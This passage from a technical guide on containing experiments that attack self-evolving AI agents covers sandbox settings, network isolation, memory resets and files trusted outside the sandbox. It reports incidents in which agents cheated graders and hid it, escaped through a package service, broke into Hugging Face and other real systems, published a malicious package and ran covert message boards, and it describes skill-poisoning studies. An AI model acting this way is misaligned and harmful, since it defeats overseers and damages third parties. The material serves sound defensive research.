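| Skill loader | Outer virtual machine | On the host only if it reads skills as text and runs nothing |
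| Skill extractor | Outer virtual machine | Trials of draft code go to the inner sandbox |
| Memory database | Outer virtual machine | No other project uses it, and the starting copy stays outside |
| Judge that reads replies | With the run controller | It treats replies as text |
| Judge that opens files or runs tests | A separate sandbox | It works on a copy that the agent cannot reach |
| Run controller, model keys and main log | Outside both layers | It never loads a skill |

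With this arrangement, a loader that accidentally runs an injected skill exposes the outer virtual machine but not the workstation. The extractor can call its model through a relay outside the virtual machine. The relay adds the API key to each request, so the key never enters the virtual machine. However, code that escapes the inner sandbox can reach the memory database and alter what the agent has learned. That could ruin the experiment without harming anyone, and researchers can use the copy kept outside the virtual machine to detect the change and start again.

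The judge needs its own environment because an agent may interfere with it. OpenAI found that models in the July incident sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, in some cases by putting malicious code into the evaluator's container. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. In attack research, the agent's output may be harmful by design, so a judge that opens an edited spreadsheet or tests a stored program is handling untrusted material even if the agent isn't trying to influence its score.

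### Settings that can undo the isolation

A strong sandbox gives little protection if its configuration lets the code control the host. The most common example is a host mount, a folder on the host that also appears inside the sandbox. Code that can write to this folder can change the host's files without exploiting a kernel flaw. An attack experiment should have no host mounts. The harness can instead copy the inputs in before the run and copy the results out after everything in the sandbox has stopped.

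gVisor's quick-test command lets the sandboxed program read the host's entire file system. According to the documentation, the command is a convenience for trying the software, and the normal container setup is recommended for security testing. A researcher who kept using the quick-test command would have strong protection for the host kernel, but the sandboxed program could still read the laboratory's files.

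Container software also has a control socket, a connection that other programs use to create or change containers. Developers sometimes make it available inside a container so that an agent can start its own test environments. Code with that access can control the software that is supposed to confine it, so the socket must stay outside the container. If an experiment needs an agent to start containers, the container software should run inside the outer virtual machine and control nothing beyond it.

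Privileged mode, a setting that removes most of a container's restrictions and gives it access to the host's devices, is also unsuitable. Researchers may turn it on to get a tool working and forget to turn it off. The code should instead run under an ordinary user account with no way to gain administrator rights. If a tool cannot work under those conditions, it should run in a virtual machine.

The sandbox needs caps on memory, processor time, disk space, the number of processes and the length of the run, because a faulty skill may start copies of itself until the machine stops responding, or fill the disk with output. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes a limit of 512 processes in NemoClaw, the company's software for confining agents. The right number depends on the task, and a limit set too low makes working skills fail.

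A self-evolving agent also needs rules that it cannot rewrite. It routinely changes its stored instructions, and its permissions file may look much like the rest of them. If the agent can edit the folder that holds both, it could widen its own access as it learns. NVIDIA says that NemoClaw locks file restrictions when it creates the sandbox, keeps the agent's settings in a folder that nobody can change during a run, and checks that folder against a stored digital fingerprint. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but a laboratory can apply the principle with any sandbox by keeping the policy outside the environment it governs and comparing it with a saved copy after each run.

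Protected rules can still be wrong. Rashidi points out that the enforcement methods in his survey all assume an honest policy author and do not address errors in the policy. If a read-only policy file mistakenly permits a host mount, the mistake will remain for the whole experiment, so someone other than the policy's author should read it before the first run.

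## Isolating the experiment from the network

A microVM can keep code away from the host's kernel and still let it send requests to any computer on the internet. Network access is a separate setting, and laboratories use "isolated" to describe at least four different network configurations.

### Four meanings of "isolated"

With no network, the sandbox has no connection to any other computer, and the harness passes commands in and results out through a local channel on the host. With no direct internet access, the sandbox cannot contact outside addresses itself, but it can contact machines inside the laboratory, some of which may be online. With an allowlist, the sandbox can contact only the listed destinations. In the fourth version, researchers tell the model in the prompt that it has no internet access.

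| Condition | What enforces it | What code can still reach | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | The sandbox has no network device | The channel to the harness | Someone adds a connection for convenience |
| No direct internet | Firewall rules outside the sandbox | Internal services | An internal service passes requests on |
| Allowlist | A firewall or proxy that checks each destination | Every listed destination | A listed service can do more than its job requires |
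| Instruction to the model | Nothing | Whatever the real settings allow | The model ignores it, or it is false |

Only the first three are technical controls. An instruction is especially weak in attack research, because the experiment tests whether stored text can lead an agent to disregard its instructions. If an injected skill tells the agent to send files to an outside address and the connection is open, the instruction in the prompt is the only safeguard.

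### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI combined two of these controls when it tested models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, a package service hosted internally. Artifactory downloaded packages from public registries and kept copies, so the agents' containers never had to contact a registry. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The containers were offline, but Artifactory needed internet access to fetch packages.

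| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent whose task depends on blocked online files tries to reach them through Artifactory and fails |
| 26 May | Agents in training get Artifactory to send requests to the public internet for them |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gain administrator rights in Artifactory |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI takes it offline, blocks the weak points it knows of and rebuilds it |
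| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping its ExploitGym runs |
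| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

The agents were looking for solutions to their ExploitGym tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might host some. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and messaging system. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched further activity from it.

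None of this improved their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader also checked how they had found it, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

The detailed account comes from OpenAI itself, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. OpenAI also reports that Hugging Face's separate investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which supports the link between the two events.

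**The network isolation failed inside Artifactory.** On 9 July, an agent that had gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then went through Artifactory. OpenAI was also relying on Artifactory's software to fetch packages and do nothing else, but that software had flaws its developer did not know about.

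After OpenAI repaired the known flaws, the boundary held for about two days. The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July and rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses that day, so a test of the boundary then could easily have passed. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website through Artifactory.

Difficult tasks gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed in the notes they left for one another. The agent that tried to get through Artifactory on 8 May had a simpler problem: its task linked to Google Drive files that its network settings blocked. Researchers who cut off a network should therefore supply the files a task needs or drop the task, because blocking access to those files gives the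 agent a motive to get around the block.

On 20 July, OpenAI at first denied all outbound network access to workloads on its research platform. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the platform. It also cut back a web cache through which some workloads could read internet pages, and prevented anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines. On 19 July, agents had used cloud credentials they had obtained to create several of these load balancers, which could have exposed internal machines to outside traffic.

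OpenAI's longer-term design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. It places separate layers of network control at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and it aims to stop workloads from changing their own boundaries. The design still permits a cached internet service for specific workflows. That service will need close scrutiny because it occupies much the same position as Artifactory did.

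### A sandbox inherits the reach of its services

Suppose a laboratory's allowlist contains only a package server, and that server can contact the internet. If code in the sandbox can make the server contact arbitrary sites, the sandbox can reach the whole internet. Someone who reviews only the firewall rules will miss this, because the allowlist still contains only the package server.

A package server also needs a boundary between it and the laboratory's internal systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a container running Artifactory, a package server, and took control of the host machine. The same day, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud service. Disconnecting a package server from the internet would not block routes like these if the server remained connected to the rest of the laboratory.

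An allowlist can also be much wider than it looks if it includes well-known public websites. If a site runs programs for its users or fetches pages at their request, an agent may be able to reach any other site through it. On 26 May, agents that could use OpenAI's web cache set up a relay on Hugging Face, which lets users host small programs, and ran a Google search through it. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July intrusion.

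Reviewers should therefore check what each service on an allowlist can contact, whether the sandbox can write to it, what credentials it holds and who else uses it. Artifactory would have raised concerns on every point. It had internet access, agents could store files on it, it held keys that could create administrator accounts, and many runs used it through a shared credential.

Indirect network access is harder to remove when an agent is self-evolving, because the agent may save a working route as a skill. Closing the route would make the skill fail, but the agent could try the skill again in any later experiment where a similar service was open.

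### An environment that was open by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to bypass a control to reach the internet. In a group of evaluations run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, the internet connection was open.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of them a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs all involved Irregular's environment and affected three organisations. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

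In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a software package nobody had published. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

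In the sixth run, an internal research model also could not reach its simulated target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The false instruction probably made matters worse. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope, but it does not report testing this. However, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on anyway. A prompt should describe the network truthfully and list the systems in scope, but researchers should not rely on it to contain the agent.

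Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Irregular normally checks invented company names against real ones, but it missed this match because the real domain was not widely known. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular's account focuses on the matching name, which does not explain the published package.

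OpenAI's models had also used Irregular's environment after being told that they had no internet access. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for operating the site. Nobody had meant to provide the connection, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in the tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026).

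An open connection can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody tests it. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. One test in *EvoSkill Injection* could take up to 3,200 attempts. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, that many attempts would have only about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one incident. Researchers could watch every attempt, see nothing unusual and wrongly conclude that the network was closed. Trying to open one forbidden connection before the first run would have shown them whether it was.

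### Checking the boundary before each run

Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The most direct way to validate these paths is to attempt forbidden connections from inside the sandbox. The test should run where skill code will run, under the same user account. If the skill loader and extractor are in an outer virtual machine, the test should run there too.

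The test should try to reach an outside server by name and by IP address, because a rule may block only one. It should also try to reach the host, other machines in the laboratory, and any internal cloud service that issues credentials. It should then request something outside its purpose from each permitted service, a step that is easy to leave out and that tests the boundary that failed at OpenAI. For example, a package server should refuse to fetch an ordinary web page.

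A failed connection from inside the sandbox may only mean that the test is broken. Researchers can rule this out by running the same test from a machine that is allowed online, where it should succeed. They should also have the test connect to an outside server they control and check that server's log, because data can leave a sandbox even when no reply comes back.

**Canaries** can catch attempts that these tests do not cover. For network isolation, a canary might be an unused address that the laboratory owns, or a fake cloud key that gives no access but raises an alarm when used. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research environment, along with automated probes that regularly test its controls. Researchers should trigger each canary once before the run to confirm that someone receives the alarm. They should also keep canaries separate from the intended targets of injected skills,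 so that an alarm indicates an unplanned action.

Invented names need care because the agent may look for them outside the sandbox. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, since people register new domains all the time. That would catch a name a company had recently taken, but it would not have flagged the package name in Mythos 5's run, because no package with that name existed. Anyone could have claimed the name, including the agent.

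Names that nobody else can claim are safer. Internet standards reserve the endings .test, .example and .invalid, so no real website can use them, and set aside some blocks of IP addresses for documentation. An agent may infer from a reserved ending that it is being tested. If that would spoil the experiment, the laboratory can register ordinary-looking domains itself. For packages, it can run a private registry inside the boundary and also reserve the names on the public registry in case the boundary fails.

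Safe names do not help if the agent gives up on its intended target and looks for another. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. The checks before a run should therefore confirm that the intended target responds and that nothing else does.

The harness should perform all these checks automatically and block the run if any fails. A warning is too easy to dismiss when thousands of attempts are waiting. The harness should repeat the checks for each run, or at least for each new sandbox, because settings can differ between runs on the same platform. At OpenAI, for example, network restrictions varied by workload.

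A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that evaluators should keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the network policy actually in force and the list of targets. If someone later finds a faulty configuration, the laboratory can look up which runs used it instead of having to work that out from old logs.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) reports isolating an agent from files, which does not imply isolating it from the network. The benchmark tests whether a coding agent remembers facts from earlier sessions. Later tasks require an arbitrary piece of text that the agent is supposed to know only from memory, so an agent that found the answer files could pass without remembering anything. After an adversarial audit of the experiment, Singh reran it in containers that held only the task's working folder and, where needed, login credentials for Codex,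 the coding agent. The hidden tests, reference solutions and logs stayed outside.

The analysis excludes any record whose error label shows that isolation was unavailable, which is a weaker safeguard than refusing to start without it. Singh also states that the run was not network-isolated. The containers kept the answers off the agent's disk but did not block its internet access. This setup was reasonable for a memory test but would be unsafe for an attack experiment, because an injected skill could read the login credentials and send them out.

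Checks are good at finding an open path like the one at Irregular, but they will rarely find an unknown flaw in a permitted service. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident. Permitting fewer services and making each of them do less reduces the risk from unknown flaws.

### Supplying packages and model calls

Most attack experiments need nothing from outside except software packages and, if a provider hosts the model, access to it. A laboratory can supply both without giving the experiment open access to the internet. The incident reports do not compare ways of doing this, so the case for each method rests on how it works and on what went wrong with Artifactory.

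**Pre-built images** are the simplest option for packages. Researchers install everything the agent is likely to need on a separate machine with internet access and save it as a disk image. Every run starts from a copy of that image, with no network access. Researchers should build the image before loading any poisoned records, so that nothing from the attack can run while the connection is open.

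The image may still contain a malicious or outdated package, which will remain until someone rebuilds the image. It may also contain credentials left over from the installation, so researchers should search for them before using it. The agent may write a skill that needs a library missing from the image. To avoid counting the resulting error as a failed attack, researchers can record each missing package, add the legitimate ones to the image and repeat the affected runs.

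**A read-only offline mirror** is more flexible. It is a server inside the boundary with a fixed collection of packages that the agent can install during the run. Unlike Artifactory, it has no route to the internet, and the agent cannot store anything on it. Researchers update the collection between experiments by copying in approved packages from a separate machine.

Preventing agents from writing to the package mirror matters as much as cutting off their internet access. From 9 July, agents in OpenAI's evaluations used a flaw in Artifactory to replace a trusted container image (the saved file system from which a container starts) with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If one had, an attack would have spread from one run to another through the package service. A laboratory can guard against this by giving each run a fresh copy of the mirror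 and comparing it afterwards with the original.

Hostile code can still contact the mirror, so a flaw in the mirror's software could give an agent control of the server. A plain file server is better than a full package manager because it has fewer functions to attack. The server should hold no credentials and have no connection to other laboratory systems, so that an agent that takes it over gains little beyond public software.

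**A narrow model gateway** handles calls to a hosted model. The relay suggested earlier for the skill extractor is one example, if it accepts only model calls and forwards them to one provider. The destination must be fixed in the gateway's own settings, because a sandbox that can choose where requests go could use the gateway to reach any address on the internet. The gateway should also permit only the models in the experiment, limit the size and number of requests, and keep a copy of every request outside the sandbox.

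If the harness runs outside the sandbox and makes all the model calls, the sandbox does not need access to the gateway. Otherwise, only the components inside the sandbox that call a model directly, such as the extractor, should have access to the gateway.

Some providers offer tools that run on their own servers, including web search and code execution. If the agent can enable these tools in its requests, it may be able to read the internet through the provider even though the sandbox is offline. The gateway should therefore reject requests that enable them, and the laboratory should disable them in its account where it can.

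A call to a hosted model sends text out of the laboratory, whatever the settings. Code that can write a prompt can include a file or a password in it, which the provider will then receive. Size limits and logs reduce this risk and help researchers notice leaks, but they cannot remove the risk, because the gateway has to send text to work. Running the model inside the laboratory avoids sending text to a provider, but it restricts the experiment to models whose weights the laboratory can obtain. Researchers who need a hosted model should assume that the provider may receive anything the agent can read, and should keep real data and working credentials out of the sandbox.

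## Isolating agent memory between runs

One run can contaminate another even without a network connection. If the second run reads a skill bank that the first one changed, it starts with whatever the first one learned, and the researchers measure the effects of the earlier attack along with those of the attack they meant to test.

### What a reset has to cover

An agent's memory usually spans more than one file. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), which proposes a way to repair agent memory after a source changes, lists summaries, cached outputs, skills and procedures among the things that can stay visible after the source is gone. An attack experiment has to reset all of these, along with the files and services around them.

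| State | How it can undo a partial reset |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | The agent may extract the same skill from them again |
| Summaries, insights and plans | They repeat the record in other words |
| Skills and their older versions | The agent can use them without the original record |
| Search indexes | They hold embeddings, from which much of the text is recoverable |
| Caches and unfinished background jobs | A cached answer bypasses the skill bank; a late job writes a new skill after the reset |
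| Configuration and instruction files | The agent loads its own earlier edits at the next start |
| Model weights, if the experiment trains them | Clearing the memory does not reverse the training |
| Shared services the agent can write to | They lie outside both the machine and the skill bank |

Some copies of an agent's memory are stored in places that are hard to predict. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found in *Forget the Lineage* that mem0, an open-source memory system for agents, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Researchers can look for such copies by giving the agent a harmless task that contains a unique random string, then searching for the string in every disk, database and service the agent could write to. They should also list everything that changed during the task, because a summary or an embedding may not contain the string.

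### Does deleting the poisoned record restore the agent?

Deleting the record that carried the attack would be enough if the agent had kept nothing else. *SkillJack* tested deletion on an agent that also extracts skills, using 150 trajectories. Of these, 65 presented a harmful action as routine work, such as making a backup. Another 65 described the same kinds of action in openly malicious terms, and 20 were clean.

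The deletion test used SkillX, one of the study's two skill-building systems, and 25 tasks designed to trigger the planted behaviour. The behaviour appeared in 68 per cent of tasks when the poisoned trajectory was in the agent's context, in 40 per cent when the agent chose from the extracted skills instead, and still in 32 per cent after the team deleted the source trajectories.

The paper reports that 80 per cent of skill-mediated attacks persist, but the sample is very small, with ten tasks triggered before deletion and eight after. The test used only one model and never carried out a harmful action. A task counted as triggered if the agent selected a skill that matched a list of risky patterns or that a language model judged malicious.

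The small sample is less of a concern because deleting the trajectories did not change the skill library. The drop from ten tasks to eight may only reflect variation in which skills the model picked, in which case the deletion had no effect.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, built a summary of its messages, deleted the original message and asked for the secret. A single direct question recovered it in about two thirds of cases, while matched agents that had never seen the secret never produced it. Recovery was easy because the summary repeated the messages word for word. In a separate test, the secret's three parts remained in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, but no complete copy survived. Three models still rebuilt the secret in 62 to 99 per cent of cases. Searching a memory store for a poisoned sentence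 can therefore find nothing even though the agent can still reproduce the sentence.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found no difference between deleting the stored record and doing nothing. The deleted value survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache.

*AfterDeleteBench* and *Forgetting Without Restarting* tracked pieces of information rather than skills, and all three studies used agents that derived something from the record. Deletion may well reset an agent that stores only raw records, but Voyager, ExpeL and AutoSkill all store something derived from their experience.

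### Why a skill outlives its source

The extractor saves each skill in a separate store, often without a link back to the trajectory it came from. Deleting the trajectory therefore doesn't delete the skill, and the agent can still retrieve it.

The skill is also hard to find afterwards, because extraction can remove the signs of an attack. In *SkillJack*, a language-model judge flagged 98.5 per cent of the 65 disguised trajectories but only 11.4 per cent of the 264 skills that SkillX extracted from them. Each poisoned record produced about four skills on average, so others may remain after one is found.

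Agents can copy malicious code from planted skills into new skills they write themselves. In the five-round test by Wu and colleagues, these copies kept three of the six models infected after the planted skills were gone. Two other models returned to their baseline at once because their copies were too specialised to be retrieved in later tasks. One of the two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had copied the malicious code more often than any other model. Researchers therefore can't judge how long an infection will last from how readily a model copies the code.

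Removing some harmful skills can also change which of the remaining skills the agent uses. *SkillJack* tested a monitor that blocked risky actions, and none of 15 attack tasks succeeded. When the team added an earlier review that removed some poisoned skills from the library, two of the 15 succeeded. The paper attributes this to the agent picking different skills, whose actions the monitor did not recognise. Two tasks are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible for any agent that retrieves the best match from the skills that remain.

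### Tracing the descendants or returning to a snapshot

One remedy is to delete everything derived from the record. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that faithful deletion requires this, and so requires provenance, a record of where each item came from and how the system derived it. When Saleh and colleagues removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the surviving messages, recovery of the secret fell to zero. However, their benchmark had a complete record of which messages went into each summary, and a real agent may not.

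Ameur and colleagues compare two ways of recording provenance. One lists as sources only the three items that most resemble the new memory, which can miss an item that contributed a single detail. The other lists everything the model could see when it wrote the memory. This is safer because it does not require guessing what influenced the model, but it can remove much harmless learning. A memory survives only if all its sources do, so if it has *f* sources and each has a probability *p* of deletion, it survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. With four sources and 1 per cent of messages deleted, about 4 per cent of memories are deleted. Summaries of whole sessions can have more than 100 sources, and in the team's main test, deleting 1 per cent of messages removed 73 per cent of these summaries.

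Developers of everyday assistants have good reason to avoid losing useful memories. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes removing a derived item only if it has no valid source left. That would be a poor rule after an attack, because a skill distilled from one poisoned record and nine clean ones would stay.

If researchers saved the agent's full state before it saw the poisoned record, they can restore that state instead of tracing the record's effects. This removes everything derived from the record, including anything the logs missed. It also removes everything useful the agent learned in the meantime. A user might find that loss unacceptable, but it doesn't matter in an experiment, where each case has to start from the same state anyway.

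Selective methods can still take less computation than a full reset when an agent is in the middle of a long task. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, replaying only the affected steps gave the same result as a full reset while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235. A laboratory that copies a saved state doesn't have to recompute anything. It would also struggle to find a well-tested deletion tool. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, found that research on this kind of recovery deals almost entirely with removing data from model weights, rather than tracing and deleting derived items in an agent's memory.

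A snapshot must be taken before the attack and capture everything listed in the table above at the same moment. Combining a copy of the skill bank with a later copy of its index may produce an agent state that never existed.

### From clean snapshot to destroyed copy

The following procedure combines methods from these studies with precautions inferred from their results. No study has tested it as a whole.

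1. **Save a clean snapshot.** Researchers stop the agent, let its background jobs finish and copy its full state. They record a digital fingerprint of the copy and keep both where no run can change them. The harness checks the fingerprint before each run and refuses to start if it differs.

2. **Give each run a private store.** Each run gets its own database, with its own password, made from the snapshot. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with simulated users in which a search of a common pool returned other users' entries. Dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of each result could each prevent this. Dividing the store is the best choice for attack research, because a filter has to work on every query and code from an injected skill might query the database directly.

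3. **Log every write with its provenance.** The harness presents the poisoned record and logs each change to memory, the component that made it, and everything the model could see at the time. The log stays outside the agent's reach. It shows which record produced which skill, and it may reveal a write to a place that nobody had listed.

4. **Test copies in fresh sessions.** Once background extraction has finished, researchers save the exposed agent and send each probe to a separate copy, in a new session. An online agent might otherwise learn from one probe and answer the next differently. A matched agent that received a harmless record goes through the same steps. Testing only in the original session would miss delayed effects: *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents with low attack success within a single interaction could still be vulnerable to content planted in one interaction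 and triggered in a later one.

5. **Export only the results.** Replies, scores and the write log leave the sandbox as plain data. The skill bank, indexes and working folder stay behind unless the research question requires them, because they could carry the attack into another run.

6. **Destroy the copy.** Researchers delete the run's whole store, including its caches and backups, instead of removing harmful entries one by one.

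Ameur and colleagues show that secrets can remain recoverable after an agent's memory is deleted. They simulated an attacker who obtained every file and the system's current keys after the agent was supposed to have forgotten 71 secrets. Ordinary deletion left 70 of them recoverable. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the keys of the deleted items still left 67, because the model had copied details into other items with their own keys. A laboratory can avoid that problem by encrypting a run's whole memory store with one key, keeping the key outside the sandbox, and destroying it when the run ends. This would not protect unencrypted copies elsewhere, such as a log or a database that the memory software keeps separately.

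Saved copies also allow cleaner comparisons. Saleh and colleagues split one saved state into three branches to study what happens when an agent writes a recovered secret back into memory. One branch made no write, one allowed it and one blocked it. Because all three branches started from the same state, the team could attribute differences between them to the write.

A test can miss a leak if its scoring program checks for the wrong format. In one study, some replies contained the secret but were counted as failed attacks for this reason. If a fresh-session test reports no harmful replies, researchers should read a sample of the raw replies before they call the agent clean.

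### How to study persistence without sharing state between cases

A study of long-term persistence has to keep the agent's memory between sessions, but it can still start each test case from its own copy of the clean snapshot and let memory carry over only within that case.

To test whether an injected skill remains active after one, five and 20 ordinary sessions, researchers can run the sessions in order and save the agent's state at those three points. They probe only copies of the saved states, so a probe after the fifth session can't strengthen the skill in the main sequence before the twentieth.

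Yang and colleagues averaged three independent runs of their 20-round persistence test. The rounds within a run depend on one another, since instructions that survive the fifth round are likely to still be there in the sixth. The 60 rounds for each setting therefore provide only three independent observations of persistence. Adding more runs would give a better estimate of how reliably the attack persists than making each run longer.

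Studies that measure how a skill spreads from one task to another, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, need tasks to share a skill bank. All the tasks that share a bank form a single test case, so to repeat it independently, researchers have to start a new bank from the clean snapshot and run all the tasks again. Wu and colleagues also propose a quarantine in which agents cannot retrieve newly written skills until a curator has signed them. This could protect a working agent, but in an experiment on spread it would suppress the effect being measured.

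### What one shared skill bank does to 100 cases

In a hypothetical experiment with invented rates, 100 cases run in order with one shared skill bank. Each case has a 0.2 probability of leaving a harmful skill in the bank, and each later case has a 0.02 probability of retrieving that particular skill.

The probability that a given earlier case contaminates a given later one is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, so the probability that it does not is 0.996. The last case has 99 predecessors. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of them contaminates it is

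1 − 0.996^99 ≈ 0.33.

The last case therefore has about a 33 per cent chance of contamination. The first has none, and the average over all 100 is about 17 per cent. Shuffling the order changes which cases are most at risk but not the average. The risk also grows with the number of cases, so with 800, the number of records in EvoSkillBench, the last case would have a 96 per cent chance of contamination at the same rates.

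Real cases are unlikely to be independent. A broadly useful skill may turn up in many later cases and a narrow one in none. A contaminated case may also leave a harmful skill of its own, which would raise the risk. *SkillJack* gives some evidence that unrelated tasks can retrieve harmful skills, since three of 15 clean tasks selected a skill that the study counted as a violation. But 305 of the 356 skills in that library were poisoned, so the rate should be lower in an ordinary shared bank.

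Contamination can bias a result in either direction. An old skill may make a new attack look successful, or it may displace the new skill and make the attack look weak. If an old skill reaches the clean agents used for comparison, it may raise their rate of harmful replies and hide the effect of the attack.

With separate stores, a later case has no skills from earlier cases to retrieve, so the probability of contamination through the skill bank is zero, whatever the two rates are. This requires 100 copies of a store that often consists mostly of text.

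### When shared infrastructure becomes memory

Separate skill banks isolate only the memory that the researchers designed. Agents at OpenAI created another memory store in Artifactory, the package service through which they later reached the internet.

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it saved a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents began to find such notes, and over time they added their own requests and replies. The shared credential for installing packages also let agents write files, so they could do this without breaking in.

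On 8 July, two days after OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents started a new message board on it by storing their messages in folder names. A ban on file uploads may therefore not be enough to stop agents from using a service as memory.

Rebuilding the service did not reset the model either. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the first message board existed, and found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, which probably made communicating this way more obvious to them during the evaluation. An experiment that updates a model's weights must therefore save the earlier weights and restore them as part of the reset.

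A more damaging case followed on 19 July, in a separate OpenAI evaluation of a different internal model. Agents found key material and code from earlier activity still in Artifactory's cache, in an area that anyone could read without logging in. They used what they found to regain administrator access.

OpenAI reconstructed this history afterwards, and its runs were not memory experiments. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes similar behaviour in a study of agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals. When the researchers turned off the dedicated memory tool, some agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

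Laboratories should list every place that one run can write to and another can read, including package caches, shared folders and job queues. Each run needs either its own copy of these or read-only access. Researchers can test the separation by having one run leave a unique, harmless marker in every place it can write to, in names and descriptions as well as file contents. They then destroy that run in the usual way and search for the markers from a new one. If the new run finds any, the reset is incomplete. Cancelling each run's credentials when it ends adds some protection, because a key left behind would no longer work.

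### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

A file can carry an attack out of a sandbox if another program trusts it later. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes flaws in four coding tools (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity). In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and did not have to break the sandbox itself.

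The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against this kind of problem, but the advisories and fixes that followed for Cursor and Codex support their findings. Google gave the two Antigravity reports a lower rating because the flaws were difficult to exploit. An attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That is less reassuring for attack research, where experimenters deliberately give the agent poisoned material.

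Pillar's chief executive argues in SC Media that the security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. In an attack experiment, those systems include the researcher's code editor, the program that analyses the results and any backup service that opens files to scan them.

Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to its agent sandboxes, recommends treating files that an agent has changed like code from an untrusted contributor. Some project files run code when a developer does something routine, such as saving a new version, building the program or opening the folder. Git hooks, scripts that run during version-control actions, do not appear in the usual list of changes, so a reviewer who reads only that list will miss them. Putting the agent's work on a separate branch does not protect these files, because the agent can still reach the whole project.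 NVIDIA advises blocking writes outside the working folder, because some start-up files elsewhere run automatically.

The safest approach is to leave the working folder in the sandbox. A small program can copy out only the replies and scores, in a fixed format. If researchers need to inspect a skill or an edited file, they can open it in a disposable virtual machine with no network access. They need to use the same kind of machine to load a poisoned snapshot kept for later experiments, because loading it also restores the injected skill.

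If a researcher asks a coding agent to summarise the logs of an attack experiment, and that agent also learns from its work, it could store a lesson from the poisoned records in its own memory. Researchers should therefore switch off the agent's persistent memory before it reads the logs, or run it from a snapshot that they restore afterwards.

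## Replacing real services and data without invalidating the result

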